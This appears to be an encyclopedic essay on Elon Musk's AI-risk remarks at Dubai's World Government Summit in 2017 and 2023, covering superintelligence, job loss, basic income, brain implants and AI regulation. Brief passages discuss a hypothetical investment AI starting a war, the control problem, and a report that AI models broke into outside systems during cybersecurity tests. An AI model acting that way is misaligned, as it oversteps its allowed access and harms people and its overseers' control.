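# Elon Musk on AI risk at Dubai's World Government Summit, 2017 and 2023

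## The February 2017 session and the warning about superintelligence

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017, and again by video link on 15 February 2023. The summit, now called the World Governments Summit, is an annual conference of officials and business leaders held in Dubai since 2013. Its chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, a minister in the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), interviewed Musk both times. Musk told governments in 2017 to watch AI development closely, and in 2023 he asked them for a regulator.

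Tesla, not AI, brought Musk to Dubai in 2017. The company was opening its Gulf headquarters there, as AFP reported in *Tesla takes on Gulf gas guzzlers* (2017), and Musk talked about the launch on the summit stage. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE, met him and told local authorities to help the company. A day later, the emirate's transport authority agreed to buy 200 Teslas, according to Fortune's *Get Ready for Tesla Taxis in Dubai* (2017). Dubai Protocol's *In the presence of Hamdan and Maktoum bin Mohammed, Al Gergawi interviews* (2017) reports that the crown prince and the deputy ruler of Dubai both attended Musk's interview.

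By then Musk had been warning about AI for more than two years. In 2014 he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence, and compared its developers to people summoning a demon they wrongly believe they can control. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* also includes his tweet from that August recommending the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

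In 2015 Musk signed an open letter on AI with the physicist Stephen Hawking and researchers in the field. World Government Summit's *Elon Musk* (2018) describes the letter as a warning that carelessness could end humanity. The lines it quotes are much milder. In them, the signatories call the potential benefits huge and ask for research into how to get them while avoiding the pitfalls. By the time he spoke in Dubai, Musk had also co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI, according to his speaker's biography, the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk*.

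### The record of the session

The conversation lasted about half an hour. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says 'almost all new cars will be self-driving'* includes a video of it, with Musk coming onstage at around 27:30. No full transcript seems to be public. Most quotations come from journalists and the organisers, who each took down part of the session and whose wording sometimes differs.

The organisers published two versions of the warning. In a press release the day after the speech, World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), they tidied Musk's words into clean sentences and quoted him as saying that researchers absorbed in their work "don't realise the ramifications". Their 2018 article has "don't necessarily realize", and Newsweek has "don't really realize". Musk presumably hedged in some way and the press office removed the hedge. The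 2018 article is probably the best text of the warning apart from the video, because it keeps more of the repetitions and half-finished phrases of live speech.

Newsweek also wrongly put the session on a Wednesday. Its article, Bort's *Elon Musk says governments will have to introduce 'universal basic income'* (2017), is dated Monday, 13 February 2017, and the previous Wednesday was four days before the summit opened. AFP, the Dubai government's notice and CNBC Africa all give the day as Monday.

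The NZ Herald made a worse mistake. It printed one of the longest sets of quotations from the session, but it quoted Musk as saying that the coming job losses to robots were things he wished would happen. The Basic Income Earth Network's version of the remark includes a "not" (BIEN, 2017), which must be correct because Musk was contrasting what he wished for with what he expected. The Herald's quotations on superintelligence agree in substance with those in other reports, so the error has little effect on the record of his AI warning.

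### The warning

When Al Gergawi asked about the challenges civilization would face, Musk put AI among the most troubling and distinguished two kinds. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, and his example was the software that drives a car. He was not worried about that, but he was worried about what he called deep AI, or artificial general intelligence. He described it as AI "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth" and thought this was a dangerous situation.

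Researchers more often use "artificial general intelligence" for a system that roughly matches people across most intellectual work, and "superintelligence" for one that far exceeds them. Musk's description fits the second term, and he spoke of "digital super-intelligence" himself later in the session. He skipped the stage between narrow AI and superintelligence, which turned out to matter because the chat models that became common after 2022 fit neither of his two categories. They write software, summarise contracts and solve mathematical problems, so they are hardly narrow, but they are not better than the best people at everything.

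The division also put Tesla's own cars in the safe category. This was convenient for Musk, but the distinction is fair, because a self-driving car that misjudges a junction can kill people but does not outwit a government. Musk did say at length that self-driving cars would put a great many people out of work. Diplomatic Courier, a magazine that summarised the session for a print report, drew the contrast more sharply, describing narrow AI as something that may be harmless and general AI as potentially deadly.

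Al Gergawi then asked Musk whether AI would end humanity, as some people think, or benefit it, as others do. "I think it's both," Musk answered, according to Neel Patel's *Elon Musk Wonders If Maybe Aliens Already Live Among Us*. To explain, he compared digital superintelligence to an alien and asked the audience to imagine that super-intelligent aliens were going to visit Earth in 10 years, or 20 at the most.

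If visitors far more capable than people were due within 20 years and nobody knew what they wanted, that uncertainty would be reason enough for a sensible government to start preparing, without waiting for proof of hostility. The same reasoning applies to an AI that capable. It also makes "both" a better answer than it sounds, because such an AI could do enormous good or enormous harm, and people would have to prepare without knowing which.

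But Musk's argument depends mostly on its premise. In the versions printed by Newsweek and the NZ Herald, he asks his listeners to imagine being very confident that the aliens are coming. Anyone who is that confident about AI will agree that governments should prepare. The people who needed persuading doubted that such an AI would arrive at all, or within their working lives, and he gives no reason in any of the reports to think it would.

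The alien comparison's larger omission is that people build AI. Aliens would arrive with aims they already had, whereas developers choose what to train an AI system on, what behaviour to reward, how to test it and whether to release it, and they can decide to stop. Musk knew this. In a Werner Herzog documentary the year before, he had described an investment AI whose owner tells it only to maximise the value of a portfolio. In the scenario, quoted by Fortune (2016), the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. The harm begins with a person's instruction, and a more careful person could have given a different one. That story would have been more useful to a roomful of officials because it gives them something to inspect.

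A defender of the alien comparison could reply that developers can build an AI system without understanding it. They do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. The system learns it from data, and developers find out what it has learned by testing it afterwards. This is true, and it is much of the reason the control problem is hard, where the control problem means keeping an AI more capable than people acting as people intend. (Musk also raised this problem in Dubai, as a reason to link brains to computers.) But developers can test, retrain and switch off many weaker systems on the way to a superhuman one, an opportunity they would not have with aliens.

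The comparison also diverted the discussion from AI. Al Gergawi next asked whether Musk really believed that aliens would visit within 20 years. Musk explained that he meant digital superintelligence, but the conversation moved on to extraterrestrial life, how long a civilization would need to fill the galaxy, and whether Musk was an alien himself. Neel Patel's article is mostly about that part of the session.

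Musk also warned that scientists can become so engrossed in their work that they miss its consequences, and said somebody has to make sure they don't get carried away. This warning is consistent with the investment story but fits badly with the alien comparison, because researchers can only be careless with something they control. His explanation seems incomplete, though. AI researchers had signed the 2015 letter alongside Musk, so at least some of them were thinking about consequences. A laboratory may also see the risks clearly and hurry anyway because it expects a rival to get there first, and reminding its scientists to be careful would do little about that.

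### Ten to twenty years

Musk's 10 to 20 years, counted from February 2017, give a range of 2027 to 2037. Whether he meant this as a forecast is less clear than later retellings suggest. He applied the figures to the imagined aliens, and in the organisers' 2018 text he introduces them with "let's say". Neel Patel took them as a prediction about AI, reporting Musk as saying that superintelligence will be like living with aliens on Earth in ten years. Musk was explaining why governments should pay attention now, so the dates can reasonably be read as his rough expectation, though he probably had not worked them out.

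As of December 2026 the period has not quite begun, so it is too early to judge the dates. The weak part is "at the most". The claim that superintelligence cannot take longer than 20 years is much stronger than the claim that it may well come within 20 years, and Musk offered no argument for it in the published accounts.

He was more cautious elsewhere in the same conversation. According to Newsweek, he said that any prediction made that day about life in 50 years would be wrong. That remark fits poorly with his firm upper limit of 20 years for the arrival of something nobody had yet built, even though 20 years is a shorter span.

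The advice Musk went on to give does not depend heavily on the exact date. A government that expected superintelligence in 2050 would still have good reason to follow the field, though its ministers might be tempted to leave that work to later governments.

### The advice to governments

Al Gergawi asked what Musk would advise the governments in attendance, 139 of them by the organisers' count. (World Government Summit's *WGS Annual Meeting 2017* also reports more than 4,000 participants from over 150 countries. The government and country counts may both be right if some countries sent no officials.) Musk's first piece of advice was that governments should "keep a close eye" on the development of AI and make sure that it did not endanger the public.

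As far as the reports show, Musk did not name an agency to monitor AI, propose a rule, or set a threshold at which monitoring should lead to firmer action. A ministry could have followed his advice by asking one civil servant to read the research papers. To do more, a government would have needed to know what to monitor, such as particular laboratories, how much computing power they used, or what their systems could do in tests.

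Some journalists took Musk to be making the stronger claim that governments had to regulate AI. Newsweek and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk worries about a future of dangerous robots and unemployable humans* (2017) both reported this, but neither quotes him saying so. The inference is understandable, because a government needs some power to intervene to make sure that a technology is safe, and monitoring alone does not provide it. However, Musk's explanation a few months later supports the weaker reading. In remarks that Korosec (2017) reported in Fortune that August, he distinguished insight from oversight, saying that government should first understand the situation and only then decide which rules public safety required. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

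That order had some merit. In February 2017 nobody had a system close to what Musk described, and Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's chat models, until that June. Detailed rules written in early 2017 would probably have dealt with the wrong technology. But Musk's advice to "pay attention" did not say when to move from watching to acting, and he left each government to work that out.

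In October 2017 the UAE appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, the first such minister in any country. Al Olama had been managing director of the summit since July 2016, so he was helping to run the event at which Musk spoke. No known source connects the appointment with Musk's advice. The closest is an article by the Emirates news agency WAM, carried by TradeArabia, in which the writer quotes the Dubai warning in a general discussion of AI but does not credit Musk with any policy. The UAE was already interested in AI before Musk's visit, and the summit's 2016 programme included both robotics and AI.

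## Job loss, basic income and merging with machines in the 2017 session

Musk expected self-driving cars to disrupt people's lives well before superintelligence did. He called them the "most near term impact" of the technology, according to CNBC Africa. He predicted that drivers would lose their jobs first, and that robots would then do more and more other work better than people, leaving little need for human labour. Goods would become very cheap, and governments would have to introduce a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He thought people would then struggle to find a purpose.

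Musk meant these as predictions, not wishes. In the answer that BIEN reprinted, he called a basic income "necessary", but he meant necessary if his forecast about jobs came true.

### The ten-year forecast for cars

Musk guessed that in 10 years it would be "very unusual for cars to be built that are not fully autonomous", according to AFP's *Tesla takes on Gulf gas guzzlers*. He expected the effect on people to take longer. Electrek reported his reasoning that the world had about 2 billion cars and factories could build about 100 million a year, so replacing the whole fleet would take about 20 years.

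His fleet figure was probably too high. OICA, the international association of carmakers, counted about 1.3 billion vehicles in use in 2015, which would cut the replacement time to about 13 years. The bigger problem is that Musk counted every car, although most cars belong to people who aren't paid to drive. Taxis and lorries make up a small part of the fleet, and their owners could replace both the vehicles and the drivers long before all private cars were replaced. On his own assumptions, drivers could therefore have lost their jobs faster than he said.

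The technology came much more slowly than Musk expected, and his ten-year forecast will miss by a wide margin when it runs out in February 2027. Waymo, the clear leader in the United States, has roughly 4,000 driverless cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Even 20,000 cars would be only 0.02 percent of the 100 million that Musk said factories could build in a year.

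Waymo's service is growing, though. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it reached 14 cities in September 2026. That month its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulators' data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The data also show that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Nobody could buy a ride like Waymo's in 2017, so Musk was right that driverless cars would work, but he was wrong about how soon they would become ordinary.

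Tesla has matched Musk's predictions less well than Waymo has. At the time of the Dubai session, Tesla was aiming to have its first fully self-driving software by the end of 2017. The system it sells today is still Level 2 driver assistance, so the person at the wheel must supervise it and remains responsible for the car, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). In November 2026, Musk promoted it as a way for older people to get around more safely. However, according to Tesla's fine print, the 93-year-old driver in its advertisement has to watch the road (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026).

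Tesla now hopes to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, more than nine years after the original target. Even then, it would work only inside the zones where Tesla runs its own small robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The company has built a few hundred Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, and sells rides in them in Austin, Texas. Musk expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of the Cybercabs (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*).

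Musk also used a weaker wording that is easier to defend, that almost all new cars would be "capable of" full autonomy. Tesla had been fitting what he believed was the necessary hardware to every car since October 2016, so perhaps he meant the hardware and expected the software to follow. But he said in Dubai that those cars might need a better computer, and in 2025 he conceded that a later generation of Teslas would need one too. Most other carmakers do not claim that their ordinary models could drive themselves.

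### Counting the drivers

Musk thought driving "in various forms" might be the largest source of jobs. In Newsweek's version, he said 20 years was a short time in which to have "something like 12-15 percent of the workforce be unemployed". CNBC Africa described this as a share of the global workforce, but "global" was the reporter's word. In the published quotations, Musk doesn't say which country he had in mind or where he found the number.

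Six months later, economists at the US Commerce Department published *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), which counted 15.5 million US workers in occupations that self-driving vehicles could affect. That was about one worker in nine, close to the bottom of Musk's range. Only 3.8 million of these workers drove as their main job, in lorries, buses, taxis and delivery vans. The other 11.7 million, including repairers, builders, home care aides and emergency workers, drove as part of other work.

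A plumber with a self-driving van would still have work, and may fit in an extra job each day. Most of the people whose work would disappear are in the smaller group, which made up about 2.7 percent of American workers. Musk's figure is about five times that. Even if everyone in both groups lost their job and failed to find another one over 20 years, that would be about 11 percent of workers, still below his range.

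Musk said that driving "might be" the largest occupation. In the United States it came close, but retail sales was larger, with about 4.5 million salespeople in 2016. Losing even 3 percent of all jobs would be serious, especially since professional drivers tend to be older and have less schooling than other workers. Governments had good reason to plan for such losses, but the losses would not have required them to pay everyone an income.

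Musk's case for a basic income depends on his claim that there would be "fewer and fewer jobs that a robot cannot do better".

### Desk work before driving

A machine replaces a worker only when it is cheaper as well as better at the job, enough machines are available, and customers accept them. Economists add that, because of comparative advantage, owners of scarce machines will use them where they are worth most and leave other work to people, even work the machines could do better. This protects jobs for as long as machines stay scarce, but wages could still fall below what anyone can live on if machines become cheap enough.

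Musk may therefore turn out to be right about the direction of change, but he was wrong to put drivers first. A decade later, AI has spread much further through office work than through driving.

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to eliminate jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study by Stanford economists of payroll records covering millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring in the same period, which could explain some of the drop. But the pattern remained when the economists left out technology firms and compared workers within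 the same company, so AI is probably part of the cause.

Musk's argument about the car fleet explains why AI disrupted offices first. He expected disruption on the roads to take 20 years because somebody has to build the cars. A company can start using a language model the same afternoon without anyone building anything, provided the data centres can run it. Mistakes also do less harm in an office, where a clerk can correct a bad paragraph before it goes out, than on the road, where a bad turn at a junction may kill someone. Had Musk applied his reasoning about factories to software in 2017, he might have warned the officials in the audience that AI would disrupt office jobs like theirs before driving jobs.

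### Abundance and basic income

Musk said automation would bring abundance and that "almost everything will get very cheap". That is plausible for things machines can make, but less so for things in fixed supply, such as land in the middle of a city, and rent is already one of the largest costs for people with little money. Cheap goods are also of little use to someone with no income, which is presumably why he moved straight on to basic income.

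According to the organisers' press release, Musk said of basic income, "I don't think we're going to have a choice." Governments could instead subsidise wages, shorten the working week, guarantee public jobs, or give every citizen shares in the companies that own the robots. If human labour became nearly worthless, wage subsidies and a shorter week would stop working, and some kind of payment would look hard to avoid. Musk's conclusion is strongest in that extreme case and weak for the years of partial job loss before it.

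The timing also matters for the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 265 million American adults would take about $3.2 trillion a year, or around two-thirds of what the federal government collected in 2024. A country rich from automation might afford that easily. A country that had lost many of its taxable wages, and did not yet have the abundance, might not. (Musk later went further and predicted a universal high income.)

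Elizabeth Rhodes, who was then running a basic income project for the start-up investor Y Combinator, sat on a panel about the legacy of the 21st century at the same summit, according to BIEN. Her project became OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory. Its main study, one of the largest experiments with such payments, ran from late 2020 to late 2023.

The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. They chose 1,000 by lottery to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month and served as the comparison group. The larger payment equaled about 40 percent of the average participant's household income.

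In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not move into noticeably better jobs. A companion paper on health found that recipients' stress and mental distress eased in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

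Both sides of the basic income debate can use these numbers. People did not stop working when they received the money, as critics sometimes fear they will, but the money also did not transform their careers or health, as supporters often hope it will.

The experiment provides much less evidence about Musk's forecast, in which people receive a basic income because they can't find work. Its participants received extra cash while employers around them were still hiring, and they could go back to full hours whenever they liked. They also knew that the payments would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep a job. A thousand people spread over two states are too few to change wages, rents or taxes, all of which a national scheme would affect.

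### The problem of meaning

Musk thought money was the easier problem. "The much harder challenge is, how are people going to have meaning?" he said, and he wondered whether people whose labour nobody needed would feel useless.

Unemployment makes people unhappier than the lost income alone would explain, but the lack of work may not be the cause. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Their days stayed much the same, since they had no job before or after, yet they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. The most likely explanation is that others expect an unemployed person to be working but don't expect this of a pensioner.

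If so, a society in which hardly anyone worked might be easier to live in than Musk feared, because people without jobs wouldn't be falling short of what others expected. This is only weak evidence, since pensioners can look back on their working lives and a 20-year-old in Musk's future could not. Some people would also miss being needed, even if nobody expected them to work.

Musk touched on his own answer when he said he had decided as a child that what mattered was learning to ask the right questions, and that expanding human consciousness would help people do so. That answer would suit a physicist better than a lorry driver who liked delivering goods on time. Sabin's *Elon Musk Says "Deep Artificial Intelligence Is a Dangerous Situation"* connects Musk's view with his interest in enhancing the brain.

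### The brain link

Musk proposed that people stay useful by merging with machines. He said people were already cyborgs to some degree, because their phones and online accounts had become a "digital tertiary layer" on top of the animal brain and the cortex, which does the thinking. He said this digital self remains in emails and photographs after its owner dies.

Musk thought the connection to the third layer was too slow, especially for output. He said a computer can communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while a person typing on a phone manages about 10, in CNBC Africa's paraphrase. A fast link to the brain, he argued, would help people and machines work as one, which "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". CNBC Africa and Sabin both reported that he thought people needed to merge with machines, but his quoted words are more tentative. He called the merger a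 "potential path" and admitted that it was "getting into science fiction".

At 10 bits a second, a person would need a hundred billion seconds, or almost 3,200 years, to send the trillion bits that the computer sends in one second.

The two numbers measure different things, however. The trillion is a count of raw signals, most of which may be repetitive or predictable. The 10 is the information left after removing whatever a reader could have guessed, since a fast typist hits about 10 keys a second and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The gap in useful information is therefore smaller than 10<sup>11</sup>, though surely still enormous.

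A faster link to a computer helps only if the brain has more to send. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that it does not. They calculated the information rate of many human activities and repeatedly got about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, for example, a champion memorises the cube in about five and a half seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. The champion is only looking at this stage, so fingers and keyboards don't limit the speed. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

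If Zheng and Meister are right, the bottleneck is thinking, so an implant that bypasses the fingers would not speed up communication. They predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that this count leaves out most of what the brain does. Standing up, or catching yourself after a trip, takes a constant stream of fast signals that never becomes conscious. The objection seems correct, and it matters for implants that might one day move a robotic limb. But it does not help Musk's case much, because he wanted people to keep up with AI in conversation and decisions, where the estimate of 10 bits per second holds up best.

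Musk had already founded a company, Neuralink, to build such a link. It was registered in 2016 and became public knowledge about six weeks after the Dubai session. In January 2024 it put its first implant into a person, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. The implant lets him move a computer cursor by thinking. Many of its fine threads slipped out of his brain tissue within weeks, and Neuralink compensated by changing the software. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials.

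Neuralink measures its users' speed in bits per second with a game of clicking squares in a grid. Arbaugh reached 8.0 within a few months. On a grid of 900 squares, that would mean one correct click about every 1.2 seconds. The company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Arbaugh's score is remarkable for someone who cannot move his hands, but it is a modest step towards merging with AI, because the implant has so far brought a paralysed man close to the speed of someone using a mouse and has not taken anyone far beyond it. The game can't settle the argument with Zheng and Meister, because players need time to find the next square however they click.

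Even a very fast link would leave the control problem mostly unsolved. It would let a person instruct an AI and see what it is doing more quickly, which would help in catching mistakes, but it would not correct a wrong goal that the AI had learned in training. A person who thinks at 10 bits a second still could not check most of the AI's decisions. A two-way link might make matters worse by giving a badly behaved AI a direct route into its supervisor's brain. The link also would not help control an AI that somebody else had built and not connected to anyone.

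Developers would have to train a digital layer to care about its user, which is the control problem again. Musk's picture of three layers could be taken to suggest that the digital layer might serve the cortex as the cortex serves the animal brain, because the cortex is far cleverer than that brain yet spends much of its time serving its hunger and fear. But the cortex and the older brain evolved together in one body and neither survives without the other, whereas an AI in a data centre does not depend on its user's survival.

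The usefulness problem has a similar difficulty, because an employer would compare the linked worker with the AI working alone. A similar comparison has been made in chess, where people working with programs could beat programs playing alone in the mid-2000s. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little, and a faster connection would not help, because the program usually finds the better move first.

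## The February 2023 session and the call for an AI regulator

In July 2017, five months after advising governments in Dubai to keep an eye on AI, Musk told American state governors that they should regulate it. He probably already wanted regulation when he asked for something weaker in Dubai. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said years later that he had used his only private meeting with President Obama to argue for AI regulation. If he remembered this correctly, he made that argument before the Dubai summit, which opened after Obama left office.

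### The July 2017 speech to governors

Musk spoke at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association, to an audience that included more than 30 governors. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he describes how safety agencies usually come about. People get hurt, the public protests, companies resist, and many years later a government creates a regulator. Musk thought society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because accidents with them harm only some people. He believed AI could end civilization, so "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late".

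His second argument was that competition keeps a company from slowing down alone, even if it sees the danger. A rival that kept going would crush it, and its shareholders would ask why it was falling behind. A regulator could tell all the companies to pause until it was convinced that their systems were safe, so none would lose ground to the others.

This supplies what was missing from Musk's Dubai warning about scientists absorbed in their work, and it gives governments a job that companies cannot do. But it only works if the regulator has authority over every serious competitor. Musk had added one himself when he and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, founded OpenAI, largely to develop artificial general intelligence before Google did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

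Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, objected. He had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. He said that if somebody had come up with an explosive gas that had no colour, smell or taste, people would have demanded a ban and there would be no natural gas. He asked what Musk wanted from policymakers "beyond slow down".

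The history of natural gas partly supports both men. In 1937 a gas leak that nobody could smell blew up a school in New London, Texas, killing about 300 people, most of them children. Texas then made companies add an odour to the gas. Ducey could point out that the useful rule was cheap and fell far short of a ban, and Musk that Texas adopted it only after the explosion.

Musk replied that an ordinary regulatory agency should study the AI companies first and write rules afterwards. This largely answers the charge of regulating blindly, but it weakens his case for acting early, because the companies would keep racing while the agency studied them. As in Dubai, he didn't say when to move from watching to acting. He did recognize the risk of writing rules too soon. Earlier in the session he had called regulations "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and recalled old laws that required a person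 with a lantern to walk ahead of every car.

He also expected companies to complain that regulation would drive AI development to China. He called this false, since Boeing still builds aircraft in the United States despite strict rules. But aircraft factories are hard to move, and an airline that flies to America needs aircraft that meet American standards wherever they were built. More importantly, his reply doesn't address the possibility that China could produce competitors without any American company moving there. By August 2026 it had done so with Kimi K3, a model that reached frontier-level performance and that anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A regulator that slowed only American companies would leave them waiting while a rival keeps going, the position Musk had described.

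### The 2023 session and its wording

Musk spoke in Dubai for the second time, by video link, on 15 February 2023, the last day of that year's summit. The organisers gave the session 37 minutes in the main hall, according to World Government Summit's *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT eleven weeks earlier, and AI dominated the summit. Musk was busy with Twitter, which he had bought the previous October. The National reported that he had dismissed its chief executive and half its staff. He told Al Gergawi that he hoped to find somebody else to run the company by the end of the year.

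AI came up when Al Gergawi asked Musk how technology would develop over the next ten years. Neowin's *Elon Musk, co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI is a huge risk* quotes him as answering, "One of the biggest risks to the future of civilization is AI." He said it had great promise and great danger, and compared it with nuclear physics, which had led to both power stations and bombs.

Musk thought ChatGPT had shown people how advanced AI already was. He said the technology had been advanced for a while, but most people had no easy way to use it. This is mostly right. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020, mainly to programmers. But OpenAI had also trained its newer models on people's ratings of their answers, which made them much better at doing what a user asked. In early 2022, its researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model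 trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

Musk added that much more advanced versions were on the way. OpenAI released GPT-4 four weeks later.

Several outlets changed his words. *Elon Musk calls ChatGPT a danger to civilisation* (Das, 2023), an article on the Indian news site Firstpost, quotes him as calling AI "one of the greatest threats to the survival of humanity". Musk spoke of the future of civilization, which can collapse without humanity dying out. The article rewords nearly every quotation in this way, changing "great danger", for instance, to "huge peril". The headline is also wrong, since Musk applied the warning to AI in general and not to ChatGPT. Business Insider's *Elon Musk cofounded the company behind ChatGPT* (2023) is a safer source because its wording closely matches other reports.

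Israel Hayom (2023) changed "biggest risks" to "greatest risks", which hardly affects the meaning. Economy Middle East distorted Musk's point more by reporting that governments might need to "put a stop to AI" to regulate it. Musk said that regulation might slow AI down a little.

No published account has Musk discussing job losses, basic income or merging with machines, which had taken up much of the 2017 session. The National (2023) grouped his remarks under Twitter, education, his working life and family, aliens, and AI. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Dubai Summit* (2023), he repeated his calculation that replacing the world's cars would take 20 years, this time for electric cars. He was still worried about work, and two weeks later he told Tesla's investors that once AI could help make cars, there would be no point in any of them working.

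### The complaint about OpenAI

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Alongside the summit remarks, Das quotes him, again in altered wording, as saying that OpenAI had started as an open-source non-profit but was now closed and run for profit, and that he had no stake in it or control over it. Two days after the session, he put this more strongly on Twitter, writing that OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google but had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

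Microsoft had just invested billions more in OpenAI, so the suspicion was reasonable. But Hetzner (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create* that since 2019 a non-profit foundation had formally governed the company that took investors' money. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, though the cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, which few investments ever reach.

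Events that November gave some support to each view. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which could hardly have happened if Microsoft controlled the company. He returned within five days, after Microsoft offered him a job and most of the staff threatened to follow him there.

Musk was right that OpenAI had become less open, but his claim that he never intended this is doubtful. He replied "Yup" in 2016 when OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that the company should share less of its science as it came closer to building advanced AI. OpenAI published the emails in 2024.

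The complaint is also in some tension with his request for a regulator. If a model is more dangerous than an aircraft, publishing it for anyone to copy makes a regulator's job much harder, because nobody can recall the copies. Musk could answer that secrecy gives a few companies too much power and keeps outsiders from checking their work. Both concerns are serious, and he didn't say in Dubai how he would weigh them against each other.

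### What an AI regulator would have to measure

Musk argued that AI should have a regulator because governments already have bodies that oversee the safety of aircraft, cars and medicine, and he considered AI "a bigger risk to society" than any of them. He said regulation might slow AI down a bit, and thought that might be a good thing.

By 2023 this request was not unusual. Ten days earlier, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said that regulators should get involved (Mollman, 2023, *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. 'can be used by bad actors'*).

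Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and AI had killed very few by February 2023, so "bigger risk" must refer to what AI might do later. Like the alien comparison of 2017, the claim persuades only people who already expect far more capable AI. They still have to decide what kind of regulator to build, because existing regulators work in very different ways.

In Dubai, Musk named the car, aircraft and drug industries without choosing between them, but the United States regulates them differently. Carmakers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of them and can order recalls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner before it carries passengers, and the Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for a particular use after trials in people. An AI agency modelled on NHTSA would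 let companies release systems without approval and would act on failures afterwards, while one modelled on the FAA could block a release. Musk's argument that regulation after the harm comes too late implies a need for approval in advance.

An example of the first kind came the next day, when NHTSA announced that Tesla was recalling about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software could, among other faults, fail to stop fully at stop signs. Musk objected that "recall" was the wrong word for a software update. This was an easy case because the software had one task, the law requires cars to stop fully at stop signs, and Tesla could fix the cars remotely.

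A general AI model has no single task and no agreed list of failures. A regulator would at least have to measure which dangerous things it can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. It would also have to measure how often the model does harm without being asked and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Engineers can test an airliner's wing by loading it to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service. Nobody can yet set a comparable margin for a model, because nobody knows everything people will ask it to do. A model that fails at a dangerous task may also succeed when somebody asks in a better way.

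Testing AI models can cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Axios reported. An agency that examined only finished products would act too late to prevent such break-ins, so it would need authority over how companies train and test models.

Then somebody has to decide which results are unacceptable. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capabilities. The US government reviewed the model first, but the review was voluntary, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI had itself set the threshold for that rating, as if Boeing decided how strong a wing had to be.

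Even the FAA depends heavily on the companies it regulates. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would probably depend on companies even more, because most of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

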